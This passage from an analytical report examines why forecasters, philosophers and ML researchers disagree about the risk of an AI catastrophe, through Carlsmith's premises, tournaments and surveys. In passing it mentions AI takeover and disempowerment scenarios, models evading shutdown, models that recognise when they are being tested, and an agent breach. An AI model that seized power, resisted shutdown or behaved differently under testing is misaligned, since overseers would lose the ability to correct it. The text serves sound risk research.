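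Garfinkel acknowledges that people can see a problem without solving it, as with climate change. Other industries have responded to accidents at very different speeds.

| Early disaster | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A medicine made with a toxic solvent kills more than 100 Americans, 1937 | A law requires safety evidence before sale, 1938 | Under a year |
| Two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon and 128 people die, 1956 | Congress creates a federal aviation agency, 1958 | Two years |
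| Boilers explode on American steamboats, from the 1810s | A weak law in 1838, an effective one in 1852 | Over three decades |
| Workers making an additive for leaded petrol die of poisoning, 1924 | Sales stop in 1925 and resume in 1926, and a phase-out begins in the 1970s | About five decades |

The quick responses followed sudden deaths with an obvious cause, and the remedies did not threaten the industry's existence. Leaded petrol harmed the public gradually, and companies that profited from it paid for much of the research into its safety. Even a mature regulator can hesitate, as American officials did when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people. They let the model keep flying until after a second crash killed 157 more in March 2019. Nobody knows how often early disasters prompt an adequate response, because people remember accidents that changed the law better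 than warnings that had no effect.

An AI hacking a hospital would probably resemble an airliner crash, since the damage would be sudden and investigators could trace it. An AI slowly gaining influence over a company's decisions would be more like leaded petrol. ML researchers can help by making such influence easier to detect, but the history of regulation is a better guide than their expertise to how governments would respond.

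AI also differs from these industries in ways that make their record less comforting. Aviation had decades to become safe, and no single crash could end it, but people could not learn from an AI takeover after it happened. AI systems also change faster than aircraft did. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every four months, as they have recently, they would grow 64-fold in two years, which is how long Congress took to act after the Grand Canyon collision. Companies can respond faster than legislatures, as OpenAI did when it paused after the Hugging Face breach, but that pause was brief.

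## Burden of proof, priorities and acceptable risk

Past disasters don't show how likely an AI catastrophe is, so people also argue about which side has the burden of proof. Two people could accept the results of every experiment on trained models and still disagree, because one of them wants stronger evidence before acting or thinks other problems are more urgent. More ML research won't end such a dispute, though ML researchers often take part in it.

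### The charge that the danger is unfalsifiable

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, argues that warnings of an AI catastrophe are not falsifiable. *Why They Disagree* analyses his argument along with hundreds of others from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show. It uses AI models to divide each argument into premises, label the premises by type and add any that the speaker needed but did not state.

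| Premise in Andreessen's argument | Type | What could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for AI catastrophe lack testable hypotheses | Fact | Reading the arguments and trying to test them |
| Claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation | Definition | Nothing, since it is a choice of words |
| Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | Evaluation | A view about standards of evidence |
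| The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary (unstated) | Fact | Mostly the choice of past cases to compare it with |
| The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine AI as both all-powerful and easily derailed by bugs | Fact | Logic, and some knowledge of AI |
| A contradictory argument cannot be sound science (unstated) | Definition | Logic |
| Arguments that are untestable and contradictory are not a legitimate concern (unstated) | Definition | A view about what deserves attention |

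Machine learning expertise is most relevant to the premise that the AI risk argument can't be tested, since researchers have already tested parts of it. They can't test in advance whether a superhuman system would overpower humanity. But Andreessen's own view that it won't is just as hard to test, because no number of safe years would prove it and only a catastrophe would refute it.

The last premise in the table is labelled a definition, but its step from "this is not science" to "this is not worth worrying about" is a judgment. Governments in 1960 had good reason to prepare for a full nuclear war, even though nobody could run a trial of that either.

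In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a scholarly version of the complaint. They conclude that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. Many of the papers define dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, which nobody knows how to measure. The criticism is fair for those papers, but Carlsmith's and Bengio's arguments do not require AI to be conscious. The reviewers also ran their search in September 2024, so they included none of the experiments on misaligned models from 2025 and 2026.

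### How much proof is enough

The slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence makes sense as advice about probability. Someone who initially puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000, and then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, should raise their estimate to about 1 percent. That is far from proof, but it may be enough to justify acting.

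The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that people should demand stronger evidence when a mistake would be more serious. A manufacturer needs to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not decide how much evidence is enough, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. This works well when ML researchers have measured something, such as how often a model attacks outsiders in a test, because a legislature can then decide what rate to tolerate. It works less well for the overall chance of catastrophe, because researchers have no agreed method of calculating it, and each has to decide which evidence is good enough to use.

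Many people reply to Andreessen that claims of safety need evidence too. A developer that releases a model is in effect claiming that it is safe enough. American drug companies have had to support such claims with evidence since 1938. Aircraft manufacturers have to show that a failure that would destroy the plane is extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean less than a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of flight. Critics of a new airliner don't have to prove that it will crash. Most software, however, goes on sale without anyone's approval. Whether AI should follow the rules for aircraft or those for software depends largely on how dangerous it is, so people can't settle who bears the burden of proof without also arguing about the risk.

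Demands for proof of safety can be just as unreasonable. On the podcast, Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run without bugs for a hundred years or more. No aircraft could meet that standard. If neither side can prove its case, Andreessen and Yampolskiy each win under their own rule about who must provide the proof.

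### Whether the two sides have different values

The revised version of *Why They Disagree* compares 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction, and the models classified 7,526 of them as conflicting. As is typical of these pairs, neither LeCun nor Yampolskiy thinks extinction would be acceptable. Their disagreement is about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the usual pattern of learning from mistakes applies to a danger that allows no second chance.

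A dispute about AI companions illustrates a conflict of values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that 80 percent of conversations made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't contest such figures but still thought contact with real people was preferable. Better measurements of users' moods would not resolve their disagreement.

The researchers found little moral disagreement about extinction, but this may partly reflect what people say on podcasts. In the study's earlier version, speakers left more than 90 percent of moral premises unstated, and the models had to infer them. It is easy to infer that a speaker thinks extinction is bad, but much harder to infer what chance of extinction the speaker would accept in return for cheaper medicine. Two people who agree that extinction is bad may disagree widely about what chance is acceptable.

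### Distraction and human frailty

The argument from distraction combines a judgment about priorities with the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms. Political scientists can test that claim, and Swoboda and colleagues find little support for it. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Technology executives have a lot of influence over policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who typically played down the risks of their products. Judging by internet searches and funding, interest in AI ethics has grown or held steady.

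Swoboda and colleagues accept that some measures compete. For example, removing abusive material from training data may reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. They cite the California governor's veto of a bill on catastrophic risk as evidence that politicians still consider present harms. Bareis and colleagues cite the same bill, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety helped to draft, as evidence that existential risk is shaping policy. Both could be right, since even a vetoed bill takes up legislators' time.

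Even perfect data on attention would not show how it should be divided. Suppose one more official could either save 500 people from wrongly losing their benefits this year or lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, the second option would prevent 8,000 deaths on average, though it would almost certainly prevent none. People who accept both estimates can reasonably disagree about which option to choose.

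The first premise of the argument from human frailty, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, such as careless design, complacent use and partisan regulation. Reducing these failings would therefore reduce the risk, and people have good reasons to do that anyway. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. LeCun's view that bad sandboxes caused the Hugging Face breach fits this reasoning.

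Swoboda and colleagues reject the conclusion, partly because people may need to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They also imagine researchers who work separately and produce results that are harmless alone but dangerous together. If that lack of coordination counts as a human failing, as a defender could argue, then every technological disaster results from human failings, and the advice to reduce them is too general to act on. Finally, they doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough.

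The empirical part of this dispute is about which failure is easier to prevent. If a disaster requires both a dangerous model and an unrelated human mistake, halving the chance of either one halves the risk. ML researchers can estimate what it would take to make models safer, while safety specialists in aviation and medicine know how far training and checklists reduce mistakes. How much to spend on preventing each is a judgment about priorities.

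### Whether losing control would itself be a catastrophe

Carlsmith's last premise is that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. He gave it a probability of 95 percent, the highest of his six estimates, so it barely lowers his total of about 5 percent. Someone who accepted his other estimates but gave this premise 50 percent would get a total of 2.7 percent.

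Whether Carlsmith's premise is mainly an empirical or an ethical question depends on how "existential risk" is defined. Swoboda and colleagues propose that the term should primarily mean the risk of extinction, because most of the discussion is about extinction. On their definition, the premise is a prediction that people without power would eventually die out. If the term also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, the premise is largely a question in ethics.

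If machines took over, cured most diseases and left people free in their private lives, but nobody could ever remove them from power, a person who cares only about how well people's lives go might prefer that world to the present one. Someone who values self-government for its own sake might still call it a catastrophe, much as many colonised peoples wanted independence whatever their rulers did for their standard of living. Yampolskiy compares people in such a world to animals in a zoo, and counts the loss of meaning and purpose as a danger separate from extinction. Some philosophers would also consider the welfare of the machines, if they have any.

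ML researchers can help predict how AI systems would behave if they were in control. People would live comfortably in that world only if the systems defied them about who is in charge but looked after them in every other way, which would be a strange and lucky result of training that had gone wrong. If researchers showed that this was very unlikely, the ethical disagreement over how much self-government is worth would matter less in practice, because nearly everyone would object to the remaining outcomes. But researchers couldn't settle that disagreement. Philosophers can show people what their values imply, but they have no authority to choose those values for everyone else.

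### What a 1 percent risk justifies

In a hypothetical case, four people agree that continuing to develop AI carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone, and they are considering a ten-year pause. Three of them think safety research during the pause would halve the risk. All four accept that a pause would delay life-saving medical advances.

| | Assumptions | Expected lives a pause saves | Lives the delay costs | Conclusion |
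|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | AI would save 5 million lives a year, and only people alive now count | 40 million | 50 million | Continue |
| Ben | As Ana, but AI would save only 2 million lives a year | 40 million | 20 million | Pause |
| Clara | As Ana, but 100 billion future people count too | 540 million | 50 million | Pause |
| David | As Clara, but rival countries would carry on, so the risk would stay at 1 percent | 0 | 50 million | Continue |

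The 40 million is half of 1 percent of eight billion people. Ana and Ben disagree about medicine, Ana and Clara about ethics, and Clara and David about international politics. Ana could still change her mind, though David would not, if ML researchers found that ten years of safety work would remove two thirds of the risk instead of half. By her count, a pause would then save 53 million lives, slightly more than would be lost to the delay.

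Other people reject this kind of calculation altogether, perhaps because they think no company has the right to impose a risk of death on eight billion people without their consent, whatever the expected benefits. The same objection applies to Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. But a pause would also lead to deaths among sick people who would otherwise have been cured, and they have not agreed to that either.

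In his appeal to company staff, Bengio writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". This is more plausible as a claim that private companies may not take such a risk on everyone's behalf. Many people could accept that, including some forecasters who consider a catastrophe unlikely but call a 1 percent risk too high. Taken literally, the principle rules out too much, since a pause could also raise the risk of catastrophe if AI would have helped to stop a pandemic, and Bengio's own attempt to build safe AI presumably carries some risk. Knowing how neural networks work does not make Bengio's principle more or less convincing.

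### What credentials added to the appeals of 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pre-training there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts received 169 million views. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent.

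Three days later, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained why he too had left. He writes that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and he thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach. In October Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave these companies.

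Their positions support some of these claims much better than others.

| Claim | Who made it | What the person's position adds |
|---|---|---|
| Current training methods make agents misbehave | Bengio | A great deal, since this is an ML question |
| Models know when researchers are testing them | Coxon | First-hand experience, which published audits support |
| Anthropic has no plan yet | Hubinger | A great deal, since he would probably know of one |
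| Competition makes companies neglect safety | Coxon, Benton | Something, since they saw the pressure, but economists study such pressure too |
| The chance of extinction is above 10 percent | Hubinger | Little, since nobody has had practice at such forecasts |
| No level of risk is acceptable | Bengio | Nothing |

Coxon's inside knowledge was also limited. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. His worry was about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This is the race argument, which anyone can make without having worked at an AI company.

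Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan to keep building. The two could agree about the technology and still disagree about whether a less careful company would take the lead if Anthropic stopped. No one can answer that question with ML, but it is a factual question, as it was for Clara and David, so paddo goes too far in concluding that the disagreement "was never about the facts".

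Employees know things that outsiders don't. They may have seen what unreleased models can do, how much computing power safety teams get, and which warnings managers ignored. Some of this would be more useful to the public than their estimates of doom, because other experts could examine it. Confidentiality often prevents that, as when Anthropic had METR redact much of its evidence on the speed of AI research. The people who speak out are also not a random sample. Those who leave are probably more worried than most, and those who stay have salaries and shares to protect. Coxon, quoted by Bengio, describes an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who think the race will happen whatever they do.

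Bengio acknowledges that company staff have far more information and resources than the public, and that this is a real reason to stay. Whether they would do more good elsewhere depends on who would replace them and whether managers would listen to those who remained. People who study organisations could say more about that than an ML researcher, though Bengio's fame in the field makes staff more likely to follow his advice.

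He also has an interest. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build trustworthy AI, needs researchers, and he writes in his letter that it lacks "time, and people like you". Its funding from the Canadian and German governments is CAN$300 million, according to the Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Sceptics have interests too. Andreessen's firm would lose money if governments slowed AI down, and LeCun's company could gain if investors lost faith in language models. Nick Clegg, one of the critics of existential-risk talk whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, was a senior executive at Meta at the time. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023.

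Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still holds shares in OpenAI. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Similarly, Bengio's funding and LeCun's company are not evidence that they are wrong. Such interests are a reason to check a claim, and claims about how a model behaves are easier to check than claims about whether humanity will survive.

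In November the leaders of rival companies argued about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said humans should stay in charge, which also made their companies look good next to Anthropic. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Newsweek, he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

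Carlsmith's last premise does not cover people willingly giving up power to AI systems. ML researchers can measure whether an AI system drives more safely than a person or chooses better doses of a drug, and most people would probably use such results to decide which should do the job. They may still refuse to let a machine sentence people to prison or declare war, even if it made fewer mistakes, because they want someone they can hold responsible and vote out of office.

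## On which premises forecasters and experts disagree

More than thirty people besides Carlsmith have given their own probabilities for his six premises, which helps to identify where people disagree. If one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent and another at 0.2 percent, the totals alone don't show whether they disagree about neural networks, armies or ethics.

### Where superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith

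Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Philip Tetlock co-founded, asked 21 superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report. They worked alone in September 2022, then questioned one another's reasoning on a shared platform, where some other superforecasters joined them. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) compares the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023, with the probabilities in his original report. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

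| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the premises about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, which include those that depend most on ML. Combining their figures for these three premises with Carlsmith's for the rest gives about 10 percent, twice his own estimate. Combining his figures for these three with theirs for the rest gives 0.1 percent. Their lower overall estimate therefore comes entirely from their figures for high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe. Disempowerment contributes the most, since Carlsmith's figure is eight times theirs,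 compared with about two and a half times for each of the other two.

If ML researchers proved that the premises on timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty were all true, Carlsmith's total would rise to 25 percent and the superforecasters' to 0.5 percent, leaving them further apart than before.

ML research could still affect the gap through the premise about high-impact failures, which is partly technical. The totals would be 38 and 2 percent if everyone also accepted that premise, and both would fall to zero if technical work refuted it.

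The superforecasters' stated total of 1 percent is about five times the product of their medians. The two numbers need not match, because the person with the median answer on one premise is usually not the person with the median answer on another. Suppose three people judge two premises. Ann gives them probabilities of 80 and 10 percent, Bill gives 10 and 80, and Carol gives 10 and 10. The median for each premise is 10 percent, so the medians multiply to 1 percent. But Ann's and Bill's answers each multiply to 8 percent and Carol's multiply to 1 percent, so the median of the three products is 8 percent.

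The difference went the other way in the September 2022 round, when the medians multiplied to 0.9 percent and the median stated total was 0.3 percent. Some forecasters also gave totals that do not follow from their own answers. One forecaster's six probabilities multiply to 0.4 percent, but their stated total was 15 percent.

Good Judgment labelled ten of the 21 forecasters as AI experts, which allows a rough test of whether knowing about AI changes people's answers. The table gives the medians of the forecasts they made alone in 2022.

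| Premise | AI experts (10) | Others (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 90% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 14% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 14% | 10% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 95% |

The AI experts thought alignment was more likely to be difficult than the forecasters did, but thought a trillion dollars of damage was less likely. By far the largest difference is on whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. This is mainly an ethical question, and knowing about AI gives no obvious reason to answer it differently. Some respondents may have misread it, since one AI expert gave catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance even on the assumption that AI had permanently taken power from nearly everyone. The groups were also so small that replacing a few people could have changed the medians a lot.

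Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Their written reviews did not persuade him, and he was unsure how much their record on short-range questions applies to forecasts for 2070. He was especially reluctant to defer on the catastrophe premise, which he considers largely philosophical. But using his figure for that premise would raise the product of the superforecasters' estimates only to 0.5 percent, so disagreement about ethics explains a small part of the gap. He also acknowledged that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, lower ones should make him at least somewhat less so.

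### Reviewers with other backgrounds

Open Philanthropy also collected reviews of Carlsmith's report from philosophers, forecasters and people who work on AI. The reviewers include Neel Nanda, an ML researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, and David Wallace, a philosopher of physics. The table gives six reviewers' answers.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
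|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | No answer | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

A reviewer's profession is a poor predictor of their answers. Tarsney and Thorstad are both philosophers who have used decision theory to study power-seeking, but Tarsney's figure is 500 times Thorstad's for alignment difficulty and 100 times Thorstad's for disempowerment.

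The premises in dispute also depend on which forecasters are compared. The superforecasters gave alignment difficulty a higher probability than Carlsmith did, whereas Thorstad gave it a probability 400 times lower than Carlsmith's. Evidence that alignment is hard would therefore change some sceptics' estimates much more than others'. If Garfinkel became certain that alignment is hard and changed nothing else, his overall estimate would rise from 0.4 to 2.7 percent.

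Wallace's low figure for timelines rests partly on a technical expectation. He suspected that people would have to understand an AI's motivations to build such a capable system at all, and he doubted that anyone would teach it goals with something as crude as training data. Developers now shape agents' behaviour with examples and scores, which counts against that expectation. He could answer that today's agents are not yet the systems Carlsmith had in mind.

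On the catastrophe premise, some reviewers doubted that losing power would always be bad. Tarsney thought that in some scenarios where people lose power to AI, they ought to have given it that power to begin with. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave the premise a 50 percent probability, thought the AI's values might be only subtly different from ours, or even better.

Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave disempowerment a probability of 95 percent, compared with the superforecasters' 5 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he argues that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so people are unlikely to get a warning of that size. He also expects them to waste any warning they do get. He describes Covid-19 as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and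 predicts that it will not even end risky experiments on viruses.

Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling, but replied that the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had changed how people treated nuclear power. If an AI attack killed 50 million people, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation. A single probability of disempowerment therefore combines a technical judgment about how quickly AI's abilities will grow with a political judgment about how governments would react.

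### Whether six steps make the total too low

Soares also objects to Carlsmith's method because someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give every premise a probability of around 50 percent. Six such answers multiply to about 1.6 percent and three to 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between them, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps. Soares's own quick answers to the six premises multiply to about 69 percent, and his answers to a three-premise version multiply to 77 percent. He thinks even the higher figure is too low.

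Multiplying the six probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose three premises each have a 20 percent chance of being true if governments and companies behave competently and an 80 percent chance if they don't, and that the two cases are equally likely. Considered separately, each premise has a 50 percent chance of being true, and multiplying these gives 12.5 percent. But if the first premise is true, governments and companies are probably incompetent, so the next premise is more likely to be true too. The correct probabilities are 50, 68 and 76 percent, which multiply to 26 percent.

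Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, another reviewer, raises the related objection that Carlsmith's wording leads readers to imagine one dangerous system and ask whether it would take over. Humanity will be safe only when nobody is going to deploy a system that could. Readers who think about all the companies and governments that might build one will probably give higher probabilities. Lifland's own probabilities multiply to 30 percent, and he puts the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40 percent.

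Carlsmith replies that some predictions really do have many parts and should therefore get a low probability. His example is winning the lottery and, soon afterwards, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He also thinks the case for AI risk needs at least three separate claims, namely that advanced AI arrives, that aligning it is hard, and that people fail to align it and die as a result.

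The same technique can make survival look unlikely. Soares supposes that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Multiplying probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive without one of the three, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem.

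This objection is a good reason to distrust all the totals, but it can't explain why Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree, because they answered the same six questions. It also involves a judgment that no single field covers. An ML researcher may know how hard alignment is, and a political scientist may know how governments respond to disasters, but neither has special knowledge of how strongly one depends on the other.

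### The tournament's estimates

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast outcomes, but not the separate premises leading to them. The organisers defined "catastrophe" as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as AI reducing the population below 5,000. The table gives the median probabilities from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

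| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters' probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is 18 percent of their probability of catastrophe, and the experts' is 25 percent of theirs. The groups thus seem to agree roughly on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to end in extinction. They disagree much more about whether a catastrophe will happen at all. But such a catastrophe would kill some 800 million people, so they could still be disagreeing about the defences that prevent it.

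A follow-up survey suggests that timelines explain only part of the gap. Among those who answered it, the experts had put extinction by 2100 at 2 percent and the superforecasters at 0.225 percent, a ninefold difference. When the organisers told them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the experts' estimate rose to 6 percent and the superforecasters' to 1 percent, still a sixfold difference. Extending the deadline for extinction to 2200 raised the estimates to 7 and 3 percent. The superforecasters seem to have doubted a quick extinction from AI more than an eventual one.

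Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 today, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would answer. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because the superforecasters did better than the experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and have often discussed forecasts together.

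The experts were not a random sample either. About 42 percent of all the experts in the tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the research on AI risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Question wording can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent with one wording and one in 15 million with another. Specialists are probably less sensitive to wording, but the AI Impacts answers about tasks and occupations show that it affects them too.

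### Eight weeks of trying to agree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the results. The participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

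The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The discussions contributed little even to this small movement towards agreement. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

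Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement.

| What the groups disagree about | Most relevant knowledge |
|---|---|
| How long until AI far surpasses people in all relevant domains | ML, economics of computing |
| How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction | ML |
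| Whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI | Biology, security, military planning |
| How well society will respond to the danger | Politics, history |

ML researchers could therefore contribute a great deal to this dispute, more than the comparison between Carlsmith and the superforecasters suggests. The two findings are compatible, because someone may accept Carlsmith's premise that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones and still expect few unsafe systems to have goals that require human extinction.

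The groups were closer on some questions. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics a 30 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very unhappy within the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450.

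The definition of existential catastrophe also makes the sceptics look more confident in humanity's prospects than they were. It covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It excluded a prosperous world in which machines had permanently taken power, although humanity would be disempowered under Carlsmith's definition.

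The best crux for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5 percent.

This figure is low partly because sceptics would remain sceptics even after an alarming result. In one illustration, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent thinks a particular discovery has a 20 percent chance of happening. The discovery would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.4 percent, and its absence would lower it to 0.4 percent. The figure is also limited mathematically, because a consistent person's present estimate is already the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A future finding can therefore bring two such people closer on average only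 if they disagree about how likely it is.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' most important questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, so a proof about instrumental convergence would probably not have persuaded them, but a model that attacked a real person's software might have. Both groups would also have found it highly informative to learn that their peers had changed their minds. Those peers might have seen new evidence, but their influence makes agreement within each group less independent than it looks.

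### Whether sceptical researchers have missed the arguments

If technical experts dismiss AI risk because they have never encountered the arguments for it, their dismissal should count for less. Field (2025) tested this explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 people who work or do research in AI how well they knew various concepts. Of these, 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The paper's abstract describes the 21 percent as those who had heard of it, which does not match the detailed results.

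People who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from rejecting its premises.

The correlation doesn't show that learning the concept makes people worried. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and working in AI safety could produce both the knowledge and the concern. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship. There were only about ten of them, but the correlation is weak enough that they could account for much of it. About 90 percent of the people he contacted did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

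Field also tested whether reading changes opinions by randomly giving participants one of four short texts, three of which warned about the dangers of technology. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but he could not distinguish the effects from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, too few to detect anything but a large effect, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for studying an argument.

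His results on individual beliefs are more useful. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing ML methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
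| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups nearly agree about self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, even though most participants did not know that term. They disagree much more about whether people could turn off a dangerous system. The answer depends on politics and security as well as ML, so teaching academics the vocabulary of AI safety might not change their minds.

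### What surveys of catastrophe measure

The best-known figure for AI researchers' fears comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which half of the respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5 percent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), he complains that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already fear AI, and that some tell respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. He also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis.

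Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a reasonable aim, and half of the respondents evidently did not think the risk negligible. But Dietterich's criticism is a good reason not to treat 5 percent as a technical estimate. The researchers did not have to support their answers, and the question combines every premise from building AI to existential catastrophe.

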